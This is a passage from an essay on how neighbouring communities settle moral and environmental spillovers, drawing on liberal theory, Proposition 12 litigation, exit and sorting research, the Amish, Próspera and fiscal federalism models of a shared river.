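For neighbouring communities this is the most practical reply, because each can act without knowing everything the other wants. But they must first agree on what belongs to whom. Ash would list its minds as property, and Birch would answer that the minds have rights of their own, so Ash may not decide what happens to them either.

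Another reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private choices. Society then disregards the prude's wish to keep the lewd from reading and the lewd's wish to make the prude read. That leaves the prude's wish not to read and the lewd's wish to read. With no unanimous preference for *a* over *b* left to respect, society can choose *b*. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices.

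This works well for books but badly for Birch, because an abolitionist's wish that a planter free his slaves was also a preference about somebody else's conduct, and planters called it meddling. Anyone who wants to discount the prude and listen to the abolitionist must already have decided whose interests are at stake. Nozick's and Gibbard's replies have the same gap.

### Offence and unseen victims

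Birch might object to Ash's practice because it finds the practice offensive, or because it believes the practice has victims who cannot leave. The same people often make both complaints in the same angry tone, but we can tell them apart by imagining that Birch never found out about the practice. Birch would then not be offended, but any victims would be just as badly off.

Offence should carry little weight between communities. Hart's argument applies to them as much as to individuals. In addition, if a community could restrict its neighbours by taking offence, it would have an incentive to take offence more easily. Privacy and distance are reasonable remedies because they reduce what people have to see without stopping anyone from living as they choose.

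The complaint about victims is much stronger, and liberals have to take it seriously. The usual argument for tolerating illiberal communities is that their members can leave, but victims of this kind can't. Yet almost any offended group can restate its complaint by naming a victim. Someone who objects to heresy can point to the souls it endangers. People therefore can't judge such a complaint until they decide whether the supposed victim exists, can be harmed, and matters morally.

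Ash and Birch might agree about some of this and not the rest:

- With animals, most people accept that a pig can suffer. They disagree about how much its suffering counts against human interests.
- With children, almost everyone accepts that they matter fully. The disagreement is about what is good for them and who may decide. Mill limited his principle to adults, and complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him.
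- With digital minds, the communities may not even agree that there is anyone to harm. What a mind says about itself is weak evidence, because its maker can shape what it says.

Uncertainty favours Ash less clearly than it may seem to. If Birch thinks there is a one in ten chance that Ash's million minds can suffer, the expected number of victims is 100,000. Ash could reply that the chance is far smaller, or that it should not have to give up a valuable practice because of a neighbour's guess. Without an agreed test for experience, neither can show that the other is wrong.

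A third party also has no neutral option. It accepts Ash's view that the minds are property if it treats the matter as Ash's internal affair, and Birch's view that they are persons if it steps in. Setting a minimum standard for all communities would require choosing between these views too.

### Pork from elsewhere

American states already trade with one another while disagreeing about how to treat animals. In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12 with about 63% of the vote. Among other things, it bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their immediate offspring, if the breeding pigs lived in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the pigs lived, and California imports almost all its pork. The US Supreme Court considered whether a state may impose such a ban in *National Pork Producers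 Council v. Ross* (2023).

Two industry groups sued. They estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2%, or over $13 a pig, and said that firms outside California would bear most of this at first. They relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from obstructing that trade in certain ways, even when Congress has passed no law. The doctrine is mainly aimed at protectionism, but the groups conceded that California treated its own farmers no better.

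They argued instead that a state may not pass laws whose practical effect is to control commerce outside its borders. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many, perhaps most, state laws influence behaviour elsewhere. For example, income taxes lead some people and companies to move.

The producers' other argument relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices split over whether a court can weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral beliefs. Gorsuch said it cannot, quoting an earlier opinion that compared such a task to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Chief Justice John Roberts replied that courts often have to weigh unlike things. For instance, when the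 police want a surgeon to operate on a suspect, judges weigh the suspect's privacy and security against society's interest in the operation.

| Justices | Can courts weigh these interests? | Did the producers adequately allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
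| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

Six justices thought courts could do the weighing, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers needed five justices to accept both points, but only four did, so they lost by five votes to four. Because the case ended at this early stage, no court decided how much weight Californians' moral interest deserved.

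The ruling lets a state ban the sale of goods made by a practice its voters think cruel, wherever the practice takes place, as long as the ban does not favour the state's own producers. The producers' lawyers had accepted that a state may ban goods it considers immoral, such as those made with child labour. But the ruling did not let California punish farmers in Iowa for how they keep pigs there. The Court repeated an older rule that a state may not prosecute a citizen of another state for acts outside its borders that neither cause harm within the state nor are intended to. Under similar rules, Birch could ban services produced by Ash's digital minds, but it could not prosecute their owners in Ash.

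A state's refusal to buy a product may still force producers elsewhere to change how they make it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country, because farmers could neither afford to give up its 13% of the pork market nor easily keep pigs raised for California separate. He warned that other states might ban fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, or goods from employers who do, or don't, pay for abortions. Gorsuch answered that if market size were the objection, voters in small states would have more power than voters in large states over what their shops sell.

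Kavanaugh's worry is serious for separate communities because the power of a sales ban depends on the size of the market, not the strength of the moral case. If Ash were rich and Birch poor, Ash could use the same kind of ban against communities that freed their digital minds.

People disagree about how much pressure California exerts. The campaign groups Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy, in *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), put the combined market share of California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, at only 6%. They also say that over 45% of US pork already comes from farms without the narrow crates. If they are right, the law burdens farmers less than Kavanaugh feared, but it also affects fewer pigs. It does not cover pigs whose meat is sold in states without such a rule. Even the benefit to the pigs it covers is disputed, because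 the producers argued that group housing leads to more injury and disease.

Congress can still override California's law. The House put a provision to do so, the Save Our Bacon Act, into its 2026 farm bill. The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected similar language by one vote, according to the AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026). Congressional leaders left the provision out of the compromise bill they released on 6 December 2026, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). In *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026), Humane World Action Fund, which campaigned against the provision, counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such state laws through Congress.

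## Leaving, sorting and founding new communities

A Californian who objects to Proposition 12 can move to a state where stores still sell pork from crated pigs. Exit means leaving a community to join another or found a new one, and Nozick's stable associations depend on it. People first find out how other communities live and what they would give up by moving. Those who expect to gain more than they give up leave, so fewer people live under values they reject. If enough people leave, the community loses taxes, workers and customers, and its leaders have a reason to change the rules before more people go.

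Each of these steps can fail. Residents may know little about life elsewhere, other communities may refuse to admit them, and leaders may be glad to see their critics go.

### Sorting by choice of home

The economist Charles Tiebout set out the classic model of sorting in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He was answering Paul Samuelson, who had argued that no market can discover how much people want public goods such as defence. People can enjoy such goods without paying, so they have a reason to understate how much they value them. Tiebout pointed out that many public goods are local. A couple with children can choose a town with good schools and high taxes, while a childless golfer can choose one with a municipal course. Their moves reveal what they want, much as purchases do.

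The model needs strict assumptions:

- People can move freely, and they go wherever suits them best.
- They know how communities differ.
- There are many communities to choose from.
- Jobs tie nobody to a place, because everyone lives on dividends.
- One community's services neither help nor harm another community.
- Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident.
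- Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to discourage them.

The assumption about dividends was far from true in 1956, but AI abundance might bring it closer to the truth if people live on investments or public payments instead of wages. The payments would have to continue after they moved to another community. If Ash paid only its residents, it could make leaving harder than an employer does.

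Tiebout assumes that services have no outside effects, so his model leaves out disputes like the one over the river. He recognised that communities may need to combine some of their functions where outside effects are large. Sorting can make such a dispute worse. Ash saves money by putting its heat into the river, which keeps taxes low and attracts newcomers, and as Ash grows, Birch gets more warm water. Sorting also leaves moral spillovers in place, since people who leave Ash in disgust do not help its digital minds by leaving.

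Another economist, Albert Hirschman, asked what happens to a place once its unhappy members leave. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) contrasts exit with voice, his word for trying to change things from within by complaining, organising or voting. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about service, and were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railways' losses.

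Something similar could happen in Ash. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 voters want to give digital minds rights, and 250 of the 400 move to Birch. The number of voters living under a law they reject falls from 400 to 150, as exit is supposed to achieve. But the digital minds remain in Ash without rights, and the share of voters there who want to change that has fallen from 40% to 20%.

Exit can also strengthen voice, as Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay on the end of East Germany. For decades, emigration to the West had removed potential opponents from the country. In 1989, however, people at home saw thousands leave through Hungary and realized how widespread the discontent was. Crowds in Leipzig demanded reform and chanted that they were staying. The effect may depend partly on whether people leave quietly over many years or all at once in public.

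### Moving because of a law

Most people who move between American states do so for work, family or housing, so it is hard to tell whether moral disagreement leads anyone to move. The US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision of June 2022 offered an unusual test because it allowed states to ban abortion. Within about three months, 13 states had total bans.

In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?*, Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2025) studied mail-forwarding requests made to the US Postal Service between July 2018 and June 2023. For each state and quarter, they subtracted moves in from moves out, counting each family request as 1.7 people. They compared the 13 states with abortion bans with 25 that had kept or protected access to abortion.

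A simple comparison would have misled them, because the two groups of states were already on different paths. The states that later banned abortion had been losing fewer people, and the pandemic widened that advantage before it began to shrink in 2021. The researchers therefore weighted the 25 states so that their combined trend before *Dobbs* matched that of the 13. They also gave more weight to the earlier quarters that best resembled the later ones. Their estimate is in essence:

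effect = (change in ban states after *Dobbs*) − (change in weighted comparison states after *Dobbs*)

On average, a ban reduced a state's population by 4.3 residents per 10,000 each quarter, or about 128,700 people across the 13 states in the first year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.9, so the effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. Leaving out any one state gave averages between 3.5 and 4.9. The response grew fastest among people moving alone, from about 7 per 10,000 non-family households in the first two quarters to 27 in the last. Families, who have to coordinate jobs and schools, showed no such clear growth. Almost all the effect came from moves that people described as permanent.

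The records do not show why anyone moved. Some may have left on principle, and others because they feared doctors would not treat them if a pregnancy went wrong. The net figure also mixes people who left with people who decided not to come. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which fights abortion bans in court, helped fund the work. Still, the timing and the matched trends make it likely that the bans led some people to move.

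The population loss is small compared with the number of people who object to the bans. If the latest effect lasted five years, states with abortion bans would have about 1% fewer people than otherwise, which Dench and colleagues compare to the effect of a 10% rise in crime. In a 2024 survey they cite, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they probably or definitely would not live in a state that banned abortion. Even if only a quarter of residents objected to a ban, and every missing resident was an objector, about 96% of objectors would still be there after five years.

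Travelling for a single appointment costs far less than moving house, but distance is still an obstacle. In *The Road Not Taken*, Dench, Myers and Pineda-Torres (2025) found no sign that the effect of abortion bans on births had faded over time, even though people seeking abortions could get more help with money, travel and remote care.

In *Why Partisans Do Not Sort* (2017), Jonathan Mummolo and Clayton Nall found that Americans like the idea of living among people who share their politics, but give more weight to cost, safety and schools when they choose a home. Abundance could make cost less of a constraint. More people might then choose where to live based on their values, though they would also compete for the same attractive places.

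### Communities that keep most of their children

The Amish, Christians who live mainly in rural North America and restrict their use of technology, baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. They formally shun people who leave after baptism, but usually not those who leave before it. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85% of Amish young people join. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years.

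High retention may mean that people like the life. Amish teenagers often have some freedom before baptism, and many Amish adults work alongside outsiders, so they know something of the alternative. But their schooling usually ends at about 14, and the community supplies most people's work, friends and marriage partners. Stricter Amish groups also tend to keep more of their children. This could be because strictness builds commitment or because it makes the outside world harder to enter, and we can't tell which from retention figures.

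Departures also put little pressure on a community that grows quickly. If each couple has six children and 85% of them stay, each couple adds about five members to the next generation. The population would shrink only if fewer than a third stayed. Departures could put even less pressure on Ash, which can make new digital minds to replace any that leave.

### Whether a right to leave is enough

The Amish practice of ending school early reached the US Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and the third from a related church, had stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A local court fined each father five dollars.

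The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that high school would expose the children to values at odds with their faith at a crucial age, and might endanger the community's survival. He thought one or two extra years of school would add little to the practical training the children received at home, and found no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society.

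Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the three children had testified about her wishes, and he wanted courts to ask the others too. He argued that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, and that the case involved no conflict between them and their children.

Kukathas would let such a community run itself, because its members can leave. In his view, they remain free to leave even when doing so is very hard, though the difficulty may affect whether they choose to. He also distrusts giving a state enough power to reform every illiberal group, because it could then impose its own mistakes on all of them. But he wrote in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that the freedom to leave has substance only if a wider society is open to those who do.

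The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought this far too little. In *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), she argued that groups which treat women as inferior often give girls less schooling, marry them early and teach them that their role is to obey. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore the least able to, and may never see leaving as a real possibility. Okin also asked why someone should have to give up her family and culture to escape an injustice that the group could end.

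Shared property can keep people in a community as firmly as family ties do. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which held its property in common, expelled men for joining another church. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the men asked for a share of the colony's assets, but Canada's Supreme Court gave them nothing, despite their years of work. Nozick's idea of agreed compensation would help people in their position only if they could negotiate before joining, which children born in a colony cannot do.

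In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished between the kinds of loss people can face when they leave a community. Former friends may choose not to see someone who leaves, and no government should force them to. But a group has no right to organise a boycott that destroys the leaver's business, and the law can protect leavers from that. Kukathas's case is strongest for adults who know their alternatives and have some means of reaching them. It is much weaker for children, because the community that relies on their future right to leave also controls the education they would need to use it. But Burger may have been right that requiring more schooling could end the Amish way of life.

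### Próspera

Some people will find no existing community that suits them. Ramsahoye argues that a true right of exit includes the ability to found a new society, and considers charter cities the closest thing available today. Charter cities are new settlements with their own laws inside an existing state. The economist Paul Romer promoted the idea, and Honduras tried it.

The Honduran Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow such zones. Opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Two months later Congress dismissed four constitutional judges who had opposed the scheme. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account, calls this a technical coup. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again to create Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). A ZEDE could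 have its own taxes, customs, courts, labour rules and police. The first was Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Erick Brimen's company runs it with backing from Silicon Valley investors.

The zones became a major issue in the 2021 election, which Xiomara Castro won after promising to abolish them. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law behind them. Próspera's company replied that Honduras had guaranteed it 50 years of legal stability, and took the government to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, roughly a quarter of Honduras's annual output.

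In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the ZEDEs unconstitutional. Flores (2026) writes in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran broadcaster Radio Progreso, that the ruling appeared in the official gazette that November, so Próspera can no longer legally operate. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not end the case. The country rejoined on 16 August 2026, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

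Próspera was still running in September 2026, although Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, described the special zones as legally void. That month it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The Honduran state's chief lawyer responded with a criminal complaint accusing two men of treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). He argued that the court had voided the zones from the start, so no appointment made under them was valid. He also said that the arbitrators planned to inspect the investments on Roatán in October. Próspera asked the government for talks (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

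Each side has a reasonable complaint. Few people would build a town if the next government could cancel its laws without paying compensation. But the Congress that made the promise had first removed the judges who blocked its plan, and later voters could not take back the powers it gave away without risking an enormous bill. If the company wins its case, Hondurans who never agreed to Próspera will have to pay the award.

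The people who can found a community may be those with the most money and lawyers. Flores contrasts the Honduran government's inaction over Próspera with its eviction of a protest camp set up by the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. The protesters wanted Honduras to obey four rulings in their favour by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

Próspera is a single case, and its founders were trying to attract business more than to live by a shared moral ideal. But it illustrates how the legal position of any group that builds on a state's territory depends on the continued consent of people who may not share the group's aims. AI could make the buildings and administration cheap without making that consent easier to get.

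### How AI could open or close the door

AI should make leaving easier in many ways for people who are free to go. Good translation lets people work and make friends before they learn the local language. An AI adviser could compare the laws of hundreds of communities, explain which ones would admit a particular family, and fill in the forms. People who earn their living online can keep the same income after they move.

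The same technology could help a community stop people from leaving. Watching a whole population once took large numbers of police and informers, but AI can read everyone's messages cheaply. It could detect that someone has sold furniture, asked about foreign schools and started learning Birch's language, and alert the authorities before that person reaches the border. Ramsahoye also imagines AI screening all incoming information at the border, so that residents never learn of a better place to go.

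AI might also make people unwilling to leave a community even when they are free to. The Amish keep children out of high school, but an AI tutor could teach a child every subject well and still present every other way of life as miserable, answering each doubt as it arose over many years. AI companions could also make leaving painful. If someone has had a companion since childhood and it runs only on the community's servers, leaving means losing a close friend. Letting people take their companions with them would make leaving less painful, though it might also let the old community keep influencing them.

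There is little direct evidence for any of this. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested short conversations and didn't measure the effect of one that never stops. The history of closed communities makes it plausible that upbringing affects who leaves, but nobody has compared children raised by different kinds of AI tutor.

A low rate of departure would become even harder for outsiders to interpret. Residents might stay in Ash because life there is good, because the police stop them from leaving, or because their tutors have taught them to fear Birch. A useful test would be to make leaving easier, for example by giving a random group of residents a grant and a private conversation with people who have already left. If many then leave, expense or ignorance was holding them back. If few leave, they may be content, but this test, like Nozick's stability test, can't show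 whether a tutor has shaped what they want.

### Those who receive the leavers and those who stay

Exit moves some problems from one community to another. If many people leave Ash for Birch, Birch gains workers and taxpayers but has to find them homes and school places. The newcomers may also vote to change the way of life that Birch's residents came for. Birch could protect itself by admitting only a few people, but then it would no longer be the open society that Kukathas's right of exit requires. Ramsahoye suggests that fear of foreign influence could even lead communities to refuse all newcomers.

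Digital minds would make the number of migrants much less predictable. If one escaped from Ash to Birch and copied itself, Birch might have a million new residents on its computers by the next morning. Ash would regard the escape and the copying as theft, but Birch believes that such minds are persons, so it would have to decide whether each copy could vote and who would pay for its electricity.

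Departures also hurt the people who stay. Axios' *People are leaving red states over abortion bans, studies find* (2025) reports that employers say the bans make it harder to recruit, and it describes those leaving as often young, well paid and sometimes in important public health jobs. Losing them can make life worse for residents who opposed the ban but could not afford to move. Shared debts also fall on fewer people. If 250 people leave a town of 1,000 that owes $10 million, each remaining resident's share rises from $10,000 to about $13,300.

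A community could ask people to pay their share before they leave, as the tax in Scott Alexander's archipelago would recover the cost of schooling. This charge is easy to abuse. In 1972 the Soviet Union began requiring emigrants with degrees to repay the cost of their education, and the sums were so large that many Jews who wanted to leave could not pay. Limiting the charge to debts that a person accepted as an adult would make it fairer, but the community would then have to pay for raising children who later leave.

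## Deciding which level of government handles a spillover

Letting people move does not cool the river between Ash and Birch, so someone still has to decide how much heat and waste each community may put into it. Each community could set its own rules, or a government above them could set rules for both. Economists have studied this choice for more than fifty years, mostly by looking at towns, states and nations.

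### Oates's decentralization theorem

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard analysis in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). A local government can fit a service to what its residents want but ignores the effects on outsiders, while a central government takes everyone into account but, Oates assumed, provides the same level of service everywhere. Under his decentralization theorem, if nothing spills over and central provision is no cheaper, people are at least as well off when each community gets the level that suits it as they would be with any uniform level. Where effects do cross borders, ignoring neighbours may do more harm than providing a uniform level.

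*Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* recommends giving each service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains its benefits and costs. A town would manage its street lamps, while a body covering the whole river basin would manage the river. The paper treats this as a guideline, since a service that is considered local in one country may be provincial or national in another.

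A small example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the river runs along the border, so each community's efforts to protect it help both. Community *i* chooses how strict its rules are, *s*<sub>i</sub>, and its welfare is

*a*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub> + *k* · *s*<sub>j</sub>) − *s*<sub>i</sub>²/2

Here *a* is how much a community values a clean river, and *k* is the share of the benefit from one community's rules that spills over to the other. The last term is the cost of a community's own rules, which rises faster as they get stricter. Let *a* be 2 for Ash and 8 for Birch.

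A community that chooses alone tightens its rules until tightening them further would harm its own residents more than it helps them. It stops when *s* equals *a*, so Ash chooses 2 and Birch chooses 8. Their combined welfare is 34 + 32*k*.

A central government that has to set one rule for both would maximise 10(1 + *k*)*s* − *s*² by choosing *s* = 5(1 + *k*), which gives a total of 25(1 + *k*)².

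With no spillover, separate choice gives 34 and the uniform rule gives 25. Separate choice stays ahead until *k* reaches about 0.34. When *k* is 0.5, separate choice gives 50 and the uniform rule gives 56.25.

The threshold is lower when the communities want similar things. If *m* is the average of the two values of *a*, and *d* is half the difference between them, separate choice wins when

*k*²*m*² < *d*²(1 − 2*k*)

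If Ash's value were 4 and Birch's 6, the threshold would fall to about 0.16. If the two values were equal, the common rule would be better for any spillover. Even if Ash cared nothing about the river and Birch's value were 10, the threshold would rise only to about 0.41, because a community that cares more about the river also loses more from its neighbour's lax rules.

In this example a larger spillover always strengthens the case for central rule, but in other cases it can weaken it. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) describes cases where local governments spend more than a central one would. A larger spillover then lets people enjoy more of their neighbours' spending, which can make local choice look better.

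The totals also don't show how each community fares. When *k* is 0.5, the uniform rule sets strictness at 7.5. Birch's welfare rises from 40 to about 62, while Ash's falls from 10 to about −6. To add these figures, we have to assume that we can measure both communities' welfare on one scale, which is a strong assumption when they disagree about what makes life go well.

The theorem doesn't settle whether *k* should include moral spillovers either. Suppose we apply the same formula to laws on digital minds, and residents of Ash and Birch care as much about minds in the other community as about those in their own. Then *k* is 1, and the uniform rule wins by 100 to 66. By that reasoning, a central government should take over almost anything that people strongly object to in their neighbours. If we leave out moral objections, *k* might be close to zero and Ash could keep its own laws. Neither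 calculation includes the welfare of the digital minds.

### Why a central legislature also misjudges

A central government could do better than a uniform rule by setting a different rule for each place. When *k* is 0.5, the best pair of rules is 6 for Ash and 9 for Birch, which gives a total of 58.5. Real central governments often treat places differently, for example by building more roads in one region than in another. If they chose the best pair of rules, they would always do at least as well as local choice.

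Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, looked for a political argument for local rule. In their model, each district elects a representative to a central legislature, and taxpayers in all districts share the cost of what it builds. With two districts, each pays only half the price of its own parks and roads, so it has a reason to ask for too much.

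The outcome depends on how the legislature behaves. Representatives may form the smallest coalition that can win a vote, spend heavily on their own districts and neglect the rest. Nobody knows in advance which districts will be in the coalition, so every district risks being neglected. Alternatively, representatives may defer to one another's wishes. Voters then have a reason to elect someone who wants more spending than they do, because the other representatives will partly accommodate that person. When every district does this, the legislature spends too much.

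Large spillovers reduce both problems. If people in one district use the roads in the next, their representative has less reason to deny that district money. Besley and Coate therefore largely agree with Oates, though for different reasons, that local rule is better for small spillovers and central rule for large ones. They also find a case for local rule when districts are identical and spillovers are small, whereas under Oates's assumptions identical districts lose nothing by centralising.

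The same incentive to exaggerate can spoil the rule for the river. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and Birch elects representatives who act as if its value were 12 instead of 8. A central government that believed them would set strictness at 10.5. Birch's welfare would rise to about 71 and Ash's would fall to about −24. The total would be 47.25, less than the 50 they would get by choosing separately.

AI could weaken Oates's argument more than Besley and Coate's. Central governments often set uniform rules because they know too little about local conditions to vary them sensibly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model suggests that AI will let a headquarters process much more local information, and a central government might use AI to set a different limit for each stretch of river. But better information about fish and water temperature would not stop representatives from favouring their own voters. It also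 might not reveal how much people value the river, if they gain by exaggerating.

### Matching grants, minimum standards and compacts

A matching grant is a middle option between full local control and a single central rule. It leaves the decision with the community but pays part of the cost of anything that helps its neighbours. Ideally, the share of the cost it pays equals the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders. When *k* is 0.5, each extra unit of strictness in Ash is worth 2 to Ash and 4 to Birch, so the grant should cover two-thirds of Ash's costs. Ash then chooses a strictness of 6. A grant for one-ninth of Birch's costs leads Birch to choose 9, and the combined total reaches its maximum of 58.5.

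The grants cost 16.5 in all, and whether Ash and Birch both gain depends on who pays. If Birch pays for everything, Ash ends up with 15 and Birch with 43.5, so both do better than they would separately. If they split the bill equally, Ash ends up with 6.75, less than the 10 it started with, and has good reason to refuse.

A central government could instead set a minimum standard and let communities exceed it. With a minimum of 6, Ash has to raise its strictness from 2 to 6, and Birch stays at 8. The total is 58, almost as good as with the grants. The government needs no budget for this, but Ash bears the whole burden of the improvement.

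| Arrangement when *k* is 0.5 | Ash's strictness | Birch's strictness | Ash's welfare | Birch's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice | 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Best uniform rule | 7.5 | 7.5 | −5.6 | 61.9 | 56.25 |
| Minimum standard of 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 56 | 58 |
| Matching grants paid for by Birch | 6 | 9 | 15 | 43.5 | 58.5 |

The United States has used both tools on its rivers. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the federal government set standards for polluters and at first paid 75% of the cost of new city sewage works. Unlike the rate in Oates's scheme, this one did not depend on how much of a city's sewage reached other states. David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro found in *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019) that the grants made rivers cleaner, but that the value of nearby homes rose by only about a quarter of what the projects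 cost. House prices may not reflect some of the benefits, such as those to visitors.

Communities can also make a compact, a binding agreement between governments that may set up a joint body. In 1961 Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and the federal government created a commission to manage the Delaware River. In 2021 the commission banned high-volume fracking for gas throughout the river's basin. All four states voted for the ban, although Pennsylvania allows fracking in much of the rest of the state. A state could therefore apply one rule where a practice threatened its neighbours' water and another elsewhere.

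A compact needs everyone's consent, so it must leave no member worse off. If Ash and Birch moved from choosing separately to the best pair of rules, Ash would lose 7 and Birch would gain 15.5, so any payment from Birch to Ash between those amounts would leave both better off. But Ash can hold out for most of the gain, and consent at the start does not prevent later disputes, as the states that share the Colorado River have found.

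### What happens to rivers at borders

If local governments neglect their neighbours, rivers should be dirtier where the pollution flows into another government's territory. Comparing places near borders with places far from them can mislead, because rivers often form borders and large towns often grow beside rivers.

Under the Clean Water Act, federal officials issued pollution permits until a state received authority to issue and enforce them itself, which happened in different years for different states. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, used these changes to compare water quality at the same monitoring stations before and after the state upstream took over. The data covered 501 stations from 1973 to 1995, and she measured quality with an index of five common pollutants.

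Water downstream of a self-administering state was about 4% worse on this index in summer averages, which earlier researchers had also used. With whole-year averages, the effect fell to 2%, and Sigman could no longer distinguish it from zero. She put the environmental cost downstream at $17 million in 1983, compared with an estimated $11 billion a year in total benefits from the Act.

National standards did not stop states from doing this, because states kept discretion over permits and inspections. Limits for sewage works of similar size differed by several orders of magnitude. Arkansas refused to impose some federal limits on its towns because it thought them too strict, and federal officials considered it unrealistic to take the programme back. A minimum standard like the one in the table therefore needs someone able to enforce it. Sigman still thought the flexibility of local control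 might well be worth more than $17 million, and suggested subsidies or fees that reflect the harm to other states.

Researchers could look more closely in Brazil because its local borders kept changing. Between 1980 and 2000, the number of counties (*municípios*) grew from 3,991 to 5,507 as districts broke away to govern themselves. A river monitoring station that had been in the middle of a county could end up near a border. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) used 5,989 quarterly measurements from 372 pairs of stations to study how water quality changed as the borders moved.

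The study's main measure was how much oxygen microbes use as they break down waste in the water, which is a good indicator of sewage. It rose by 1.5% to 3% for every kilometre closer a station was to where the river left the county. Each additional border the river crossed added about 3%. For a typical station, a county split that created one new border and cut the distance to the exit from six kilometres to three raised this pollution by about 9%. That brought average water close to the level at which it becomes unfit for recreation.

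Counties have considerable control over where people build and whether they get sewers. Satellite images of night-time lights suggest that settlements grew slightly faster along the last stretch of river before the border. Lipscomb and Mobarak found no similar pattern for pollution from soil erosion, which a county cannot easily steer towards its neighbours, or in the years before a county split. Counties did not split at random, but these checks make it hard to explain the results unless counties neglected people downstream to some extent.

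Brazilian counties are allowed to set environmental rules stricter than the national minimum, but this doesn't help much when the people who would benefit live in the next county.

Joint bodies may do better. Brazil has set up committees in which federal, state and county officials, water users and citizens' groups negotiate over a river basin. Pollution rose by about 2.1% per kilometre towards the border where the river leaves a county if no committee operated, and by about 0.3% if one did. But only 23 monitoring stations had a committee, and the difference could be due to chance. In Lipscomb and Mobarak's published estimates, the increase is about 2.9% per kilometre when neighbouring mayors belong to the same party and 3.0% when they don't, which does not support their claim that the border effect disappears when the parties match.

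Hatfield and Kosec found in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* that U.S. metropolitan areas divided among more local governments have dirtier air. To rule out the possibility that pollution affected the number of governments, they predicted that number from natural features of the landscape. They estimate that the extra pollution reduces house values by at least 3%.

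These findings matter for anyone who hopes that abundance will let people found many new communities, because each new border can make outsiders of some neighbours. Grants can also encourage communities to split. *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026) explains that generous federal subsidies helped drive the splitting of local governments in Brazil, until a constitutional amendment in 1996 made it much harder. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart note that countries elsewhere are still decentralising taxes and spending, even though globalisation and environmental crises might seem to favour central control.

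### Guns and cannabis

People on both banks of a river usually want clean water, even if they disagree about how much to pay for it. With guns and drugs, one community may see its neighbour's protective law as a violation of freedom. In that case, a central government that sets a minimum standard is favouring one community's values over the other's.

Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, studied guns that police recovered from crimes and traced to the state they came from. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and flows were larger between nearby states. Knight also found that criminals were more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws. Police do not trace every gun, and states differ in many ways besides their laws, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Brazilian study. But the pattern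 is what one would expect if strict laws raised the local price of illegal guns and traffickers bought guns in other states to sell there.

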